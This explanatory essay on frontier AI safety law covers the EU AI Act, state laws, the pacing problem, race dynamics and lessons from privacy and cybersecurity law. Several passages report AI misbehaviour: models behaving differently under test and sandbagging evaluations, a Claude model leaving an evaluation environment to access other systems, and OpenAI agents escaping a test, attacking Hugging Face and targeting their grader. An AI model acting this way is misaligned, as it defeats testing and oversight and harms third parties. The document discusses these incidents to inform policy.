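# Frontier AI safety law: what it can take from cybersecurity and privacy law, and whether regulators can keep pace with new models

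## Background: frontier models, the laws that now cover them, and the problem of pace

Frontier AI safety law consists of public rules meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, such as an attack that kills dozens of people or does a billion dollars of damage. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California and New York followed with the first American state laws in late 2025. Most of the measures in these laws already existed in other fields. Cybersecurity and data-privacy law had long used written risk plans, outside audits and duties to report incidents.

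Borrowing from cybersecurity and privacy law rests on the idea that AI safety law should develop as they did. Those laws grew in stages, as breaches exposed gaps and legislators filled them, and duties under AI safety law would likewise tighten as models become more capable. A handful of companies now decide how much risk to the public a new model may carry, and supporters of legislation think the public should decide. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early version of this case. It called industry self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to give sufficient protection without government intervention. By contrast, when six companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police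 themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### What counts as a frontier model

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many different tasks. Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They wrote "could" because nobody knows for certain what a new model can do until it has been tested, and many of the precautions they proposed come before that point. Their definition leaves out narrow systems, such as one that searches only for toxic molecules. Such a system may be very dangerous, but they thought more targeted rules would suit it better.

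They also admitted that their wording was not precise enough for a regulation. They suggested using the amount of computation in training as a first approximation. Legislators have mostly done this, setting a threshold in operations (FLOP) and treating any model above it as a frontier model. The threshold roughly identifies the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which is what people ordinarily mean by the term.

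At the federal level, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Mondaq (2026), a legal-news service, noted that this definition may interact with the state laws, which define the models they cover by computing power. A model could plausibly fall under the Illinois act but not the federal order.

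### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first gather and clean a large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its internal connections when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet specialised for any task. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples, or reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. They alternate between refining and testing the model until it meets their specification. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is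 one reason so few companies do it.

Some of the tests check whether a model is dangerous. An evaluation may measure whether the model has the knowledge to help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and look for ways around the safeguards. Companies and governments base major release decisions partly on the results, which are less reliable than that use would suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in the two. In experiments, some models have also underperformed during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. If a red team finds no way around the safeguards, one may still exist, particularly if the team had little time or limited access.

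Developers often use their models internally before releasing them, and according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. A law that applies only from the day of release does not cover this earlier period, when things can already go wrong. Three developers have disclosed incidents that happened in testing, with no customer involved. Anthropic reported four cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own.

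Companies usually release a model together with other software, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests. A company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training) for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, other people can copy and alter the model without the developer seeing, so misuse becomes harder to prevent or trace. Developers also keep refining the models on their own servers after release, so the version in use may differ slightly from the one a regulator examined months earlier.

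### The harms these laws address

Frontier safety law covers rare and very large harms, which excludes most of what can go wrong with AI, such as biased hiring software or bad medical advice. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which precedes the signed act, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers risks from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so internal use counts. The European list is somewhat wider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. It also includes harmful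 manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which are harder to measure in deaths or dollars.

The evidence is uneven across these harms. With weapons, the fear is that a model will give novices expert help they could not get before. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe. Bengio and colleagues report that two years later several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than a finding that the models do help, but it is a large change from 2023.

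Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks, according to AI companies' own security analyses. Loss of control, in which a system acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily stop it, is the most speculative of the three. The testing incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are relevant because models went where their developers did not intend, but they were far less serious than an event that kills 50 people.

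### The instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Kind | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding law | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary means of meeting the Act's duties | In use; most of the relevant developers have signed |
| California SB 53 | Binding state law | Law since late 2025; in effect since January 2026 |
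| New York RAISE Act | Binding state law | Law since late 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding state law | Law since 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some main duties from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government review before release | In force since 2 June 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments by six companies | Dates from 29 September 2026; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
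| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Proposals in the US Congress | None is law; the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by a government institute | No AI bill as of September 2026 |
| China | Binding administrative measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding law | In force since January 2026 |

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. Capitol News Illinois said the Illinois act mirrors the California and New York laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also found that Illinois largely modelled its text on those two laws, but added the first duty in any state to hire independent auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because the big developers operate in all three states.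 Illinois places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreement with developers. Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it expressly withholds any authority for mandatory licensing. The terms were hard to learn. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a White House meeting in August at which companies discussed them with officials. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still calling on the president to publish the framework.

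The Accord followed three weeks later. It creates no legal duties, but it includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026.

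Another federal proposal, besides the three bills in the table, is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

The European Union has the most developed system. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine them or have a model withdrawn. The Commission nevertheless describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

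China and South Korea both have binding rules. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to services for the public and mainly regulate what those services produce. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. China also added AI to its Cybersecurity Law through amendments that took effect in January 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the Western frontier laws because it requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks, but the government has held off on fines for at least the first year.

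The United Kingdom has no AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. Mondaq reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it, which had not happened before with a major model. The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated law. OpenAI had also suggested AI-specific rules for Britain. The government had hinted at a bill for some time but had not published a consultation.

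### The problem of pace

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the law does not require a safety framework or an audit from large developers until January 2028. Eighteen months is an ordinary delay in legislation but a long time in AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

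Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2011 work by Gary Marchant and others, and defines it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Calling it an "inability" comes close to assuming that regulators can't keep pace. A more cautious definition is that law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs.

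A slow law may also end up measuring the wrong thing. Compute thresholds count the computation used to train a model, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computation each time it answers a question. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make the thresholds less effective.

Sometimes the technical standards that a law relies on are not ready in time. The EU's separate rules for "high-risk" AI, which cover sensitive uses rather than frontier models as such, were due to apply in full on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, key standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. It postponed the rules to December 2027, and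 to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Faster procedure would help with all of that, but not with the older Collingridge dilemma, which Carvão and colleagues take from David Collingridge's work of 1980. A government can still steer a technology in its early years but does not yet know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would solve the pacing problem but still not know what to put in the law. There are already signs of dependence. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that fixing a fault after deployment disrupts the services built on them.

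Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting choice as an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly and evidence about risks arrives slowly, so policymakers may have to decide before they know much. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. The risk of acting early deserves as much attention as the risk of waiting, because rules are hard to remove once companies have built compliance departments around them and agencies have an interest in keeping them.

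Evidence is scarce partly because the science of testing is immature, and partly because developers do not disclose everything they know about their models. A law can address the second cause. Several governments have begun to require safety disclosures and incident reports, or to protect whistleblowers, partly to learn more before regulating further. Bengio and colleagues think these measures are too recent for anyone to say how useful they will be. In the meantime, where no law applies, the company that built a new model decides whether it is safe enough to release.

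## Deciding whether to legislate: what happens when companies make the safety decisions

There is a case for legislating even if AI companies are careful. A careful company can lose customers to a rival that tests less, and it would pay for only part of the damage if its model caused a disaster. It also holds most of the evidence about its own models, and voters did not choose it to weigh the risk for everyone else.

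Companies talk mostly about competition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" on safety in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told employees the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*).

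A company can't lose more than it owns, so a company worth $100 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it. Its owners have little financial reason to consider the other $400 billion, which economists call an externality, when they decide whether another month of testing is worth the money.

Outsiders mostly learn what a company chooses to tell them. Even David Sacks, who opposes new rules and chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman "I don't see what you see in the lab", as quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

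The democratic objection is different because it would hold even if companies always decided well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection implies that legislators have a better claim to make these decisions, not that they would make better ones.

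### A release game for two companies

Economists have built formal models of AI races for at least a decade. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) surveys several models of why developers might neglect safety. A very simple version shows the main idea.

Suppose companies A and B have equally good models nearly ready, and each must choose between releasing now and spending three more months on testing. The numbers are invented. The market is worth 100. If both release at the same time, early or late, they get 50 each. If only one releases early, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each early release also risks an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and this risk costs each company 15 on average.

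| | B delays | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 5, B gets 65 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 65, B gets 5 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

If B delays, A gets 50 by delaying and 65 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 5 by delaying and 20 by releasing. A gets 15 more by releasing in either case, so it releases. B reasons the same way, so both release and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by delaying. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

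Suppose a regulator fines any early release 20. If B delays, releasing early now brings a company 45, less than the 50 it would get by delaying. If B releases early, doing the same brings 0, less than the 5 from delaying. Both companies therefore delay, and each is 30 better off than without the rule. So a company could sincerely ask for regulation while continuing to race. The fine has to exceed 15, the advantage of releasing early. If the regulator catches only half of early releases, the fine has to exceed 30.

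The table leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each early release also does 60 of damage to the public on average. If courts made the company pay for all of it, releasing alone would bring the company only 5, so it would wait even without a regulator. But a company that could pay only a fifth of the damage, or 12, would still release early, because 12 is less than the 15 it gains. Liability can therefore deter early release just as a fine can, as long as the company can pay.

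All of this depends on the prize for being first, which is 30 in the example. If it were below 15, both companies would delay even without a law. Sacks more or less claims that this is the real situation. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. Amodei also thinks markets can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. thezvi, a critic who wants more caution, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that racing on both safety and capability is a poor deal if the safety standard at the "top"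 is still inadequate.

A rule that binds only companies A and B could also let a company C that it doesn't cover get ahead of them. This is why arguments about slowing down so often turn into arguments about China, which Sacks thinks is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

### What companies did when caution became expensive

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under its if-then commitments, the company would apply a matching set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and would pause development if it could not apply them. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause.

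Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. It also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the need for safeguards that no single company could build. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

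Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Millennium Post's *AI Beyond Regulatory Reach?* calls the episode "a market design problem" rather than a moral failure, which is close to what the game predicts.

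But Anthropic also says in the policy that this scenario "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before competitive pressure had made it too hard to keep, because it expected that to happen. The promise was also weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor, and that the second version widened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had.

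Williams and Freund found that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They first viewed the revision negatively but became more positive, partly because Anthropic now publishes an overall risk assessment every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

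Some of the new commitments depend on what rivals do. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. In the game's terms, it promises to wait when it would lose little by waiting or when the other player is waiting too. This strategy is reasonable, but it requires good information about competitors, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack that information.

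Two months later Anthropic made a decision that fits the game less well. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected technology companies and infrastructure providers so that they could repair their software first (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Amodei later said that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

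Outside evidence suggests that the restriction was more than marketing. The UK's AI Security Institute called the model a step up over earlier ones, and in May it tested a newer version on two simulated networks built for practising attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version broke through the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. So a company with a lead held back a dangerous product at some cost to itself, though no law required it to.

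ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the same institute, although it had given American testing organisations access. Its reason is unclear. Some British officials suspected that Washington, which had briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June, had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it and the company declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The decision is therefore poor evidence about competition, but it does show that under voluntary testing the institute had no right to the model or even to an explanation. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. By October the institute and Anthropic had published a joint review of an earlier model,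 Mythos 5, so their relationship had not ended.

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and they tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward), slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. If competition always beat caution, we would not expect OpenAI to have done this. It may have acted from conscience, from fear of lawsuits, or because customers don't want agents that attack strangers, and we can't tell which from its conduct.

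In November Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches, a sceptical technology blog, observed that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new run begin. Anthropic had also kept releasing products, including new models ten days before its stock-market listing. The delay could be real and still be a small sacrifice, and because outsiders have no good way to measure it, rivals have little reason to match it.

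### Executives ask for rules, and consumers sue

Amodei argued for binding law in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei writes that this was right in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. He changed his mind because of Mythos Preview, and now wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing of large models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic published a similar legislative proposal with the essay.

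*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face agents would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving evaluators this access.

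Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that the forecast is given without supporting reasoning. The agents misbehaved in a test with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and the forecast doesn't include an explanation of how to get from that test to the whole internet in a year. This objection seems right. The incident is a good reason for concern because it shows that developers can lose control of agents in testing, but it can't support a forecast of when something will happen.

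Amodei thinks a pause would have been nearly useless in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour, whereas current models give researchers plenty to study. Gan's economic model suggests that time may matter less than the resources companies devote to safety. In a scenario where full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Starting from 25 percent, the chance falls to 14 percent. Gan stresses that the starting figures are assumptions, so the results are useful for comparing policies but of little use for estimating the actual danger.

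Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei preferred regulation that would cover unwilling companies too. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

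This second route could violate competition law. In the game, the companies could escape the bad outcome by agreeing to wait, but cartels also agree to hold back products. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The agreement is only alleged, and executives can publicly agree that slowing down is a good idea without making a deal to do it. Still, the law firm Holland & Knight thinks pacing agreements carry a serious legal risk and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

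The proposed antitrust waiver has little support outside the large companies. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms have questioned whether it would strengthen the biggest players, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The dispute helps the case for legislation. If a statute required companies to wait, they would not need an agreement with one another, and those that might profit from the wait would not decide how long it lasts.

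### The case for relying on existing law

Critics of new legislation point out that large companies often like regulation. Il Foglio notes that organisations spent $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, about one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main market regulators. It doubts that they spent the money to get fewer rules. A company that already pays for evaluators gains an advantage if the state makes its rivals pay for them too. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, predicts that the burden will crush new companies that can't afford large compliance departments.

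A second article, Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), distinguishes Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which is credible because it burdens the company itself, from its other proposals, which are demands that would bind competitors too. In the game, however, a sincere company would make the same demands, because a rule that binds only one player doesn't solve the problem. It is therefore hard to infer a company's motive from its demands. The details of a law are more informative, especially whom it exempts. The Illinois act reserves its heaviest duties for high-revenue developers, which weakens the claim about start-ups, though a company just below the revenue threshold might still be affected.

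*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes the most thorough case against legislating. It argues that new technologies from the printing press to the elevator have produced wonder, then fear, then legislation, which has tended to protect established companies and age badly. In Dickinson's view, legislators can't gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good technical rules would need, and agencies often leave their rules alone because the procedures for amending them are so burdensome. Dickinson also argues that the general law of injury, contract and fraud already applies to AI, and that judges can adapt it case by case as real disputes arise.

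Anthropic revised its safety policy four times in 29 months, partly to correct early errors. The first version required a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. The company later found that this led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, so it changed the interval to six months. The policy had also required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive independently, but the company later decided that this level didn't call for them. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into a statute, both mistakes might still be law. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) had recommended this kind of trial and revision because mature methods for managing AI risk could take decades to develop. But the company used the same freedom to remove its commitment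 to pause, and Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led that revision.

Existing law has also made one company's claim about its training schedule more believable. Anthropic disclosed its training delay in the prospectus for its share sale a month before Amodei announced it. Tech Trenches, which distrusts nearly everything else about the delay, accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The long-standing general rule against misleading investors did more to support the claim than any AI law, but it did so because the delay mattered to investors, and many facts about safety may not.

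Sacks argues that liability gives companies enough reason to be careful, since they face "massive product-liability exposure" if a model enables a severe cyberattack. That exposure may well be part of why OpenAI stopped work after July. The argument is quite strong for ordinary harms, because victims can sue and the company can pay. It is weaker for the harms that frontier laws address, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and victims may struggle to prove which model contributed.

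Liability and regulation can coexist, though. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability", but by the end of November, according to Mynavi News, Amodei wanted a company to remain liable for damage caused by its own carelessness even if it had followed every AI rule. The remaining dispute is over whether the law should do anything before damage occurs. The July incident is a good test because 1,200 agents escaped the control of one of the world's leading developers, yet by Amodei's account the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. Hugging Face could have sued, but it would have recovered very little.

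## What cybersecurity and privacy law offer as a model, and where the comparison fails

Legislators have argued about whether to act before damage occurs since governments began keeping records on computers. In the United States, they usually waited for a scandal and then passed a narrow law in response. The European Union eventually wrote one general law covering almost every organisation that handles personal data. Legislators working on AI have borrowed from both approaches.

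Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, suggested that privacy law could show how to regulate AI's data, cybersecurity law its algorithms, and consumer protection law its dealings with users. Wu and Liu expected the United States to regulate AI one industry at a time, as it had in those fields. The state frontier laws instead cover a type of model, whatever industry uses it, but most of their parts still come from the older fields.

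### Fifty years of privacy and security law

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, begin the American history of privacy law in 1965, when the Johnson administration proposed combining federal records in a single database. Critics warned Congress that a computer "neither forgives nor forgets", and the plan went no further. In 1973 advisers to the federal health and education department proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice. It would have banned secret databases, let people see and correct their own records, and allowed organisations to use data only for the purpose they had collected it for. Congress wrote these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, which bound only federal agencies.

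Ramzanali and Lenhart blame this gap on a turn against regulation that began under President Carter and continued under President Reagan. Congress passed narrow laws instead. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limited federal agencies' access to bank records but did not restrict what the banks themselves did with them. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which covers little beyond video records, passed after a reporter obtained the video rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee.

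When business moved onto the internet in the 1990s, no general law covered what companies did with personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used its general power over "unfair or deceptive" practices to police them. For years it mostly pursued companies that had broken their own privacy promises. According to MLex, Lina Khan, a former chair of the agency, and Samuel Levine, its former head of consumer protection, argue that the FTC cut back its use of its power over unfair practices in the 1980s and returned to it in earnest only in 2022.

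How an agency uses a general power also depends on who leads it. In 2024 the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leaders, it withdrew the order because nobody had alleged that Rytr itself had created deceptive material (Hancock, 2026, *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*). Waiting for actual harm is reasonable for fake reviews, but it would be a bad standard for a model that might help somebody kill dozens of people. By October 2026 the FTC was reportedly investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* mentions the investigation and warns that no statute clearly limits what the executive branch may do to AI companies.

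The states filled some of the gaps. California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, and by 2018 every other state had one. By June 2023, nine states had also passed comprehensive privacy laws (Johnson 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*).

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 to replace its 1995 data protection directive, and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The GDPR defines personal data as anything relating to a person, including online identifiers. It gives people rights to see, correct, delete and move their data. Firms must have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and must assess the risks of using it. Johnson cites a count of 162 countries with data privacy laws by early 2023, up from 120 in 2017.

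Security law grew alongside privacy law. American financial firms have had to keep written security programmes since 2003. The EU set security duties for essential services such as power and transport in 2016, widened them in 2022, and in 2024 passed the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers makers of software and connected devices. The rules for essential services are in some ways the most similar to frontier AI law, because they aim to prevent large failures that would hurt people who never dealt with the company. The GDPR mainly protects individuals whose data a company holds.

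### The early internet, tobacco and seat belts

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in several older technologies. They wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, who had asked for advice in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill.

The most relevant case from cybersecurity and privacy law is the early internet, whose designers built it for a small community that trusted its members. As early as 1976, an article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and described most operating systems as too complex and disorganised to secure easily. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself in ways he had not intended, he could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised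 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines. A court convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the weaknesses remained. By 2002 so many companies, governments and users relied on the network that the flaws were effectively permanent.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices are hard to undo and that the opportunity to shape them does not last. They add that when a legislature does nothing, courts apply older laws case by case. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports a similar view from Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers. Goodman said that after three decades without a law on social media, liability suits had to serve in place of one, most recently in a $17 billion settlement between Meta and state attorneys general.

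The internet case is good evidence that insecure designs persist. It is weaker evidence for early legislation, because Bommasani and colleagues do not identify a law that would have fixed the problem in 1976, when one available remedy was cheaper hardware. They are also unclear about what the missed opportunity cost, putting it at millions of dollars a year but then estimating consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

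In June 2025, some writers thought AI differed from the internet partly because developers could test models in isolation. About a year later, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so AI and the internet now look more alike.

Two of their other cases concern companies that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American regulation, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. In a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, researchers warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's own researchers later modelled warming fairly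 accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues infer that governments should make companies disclose what they know and have outsiders check it, though they say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

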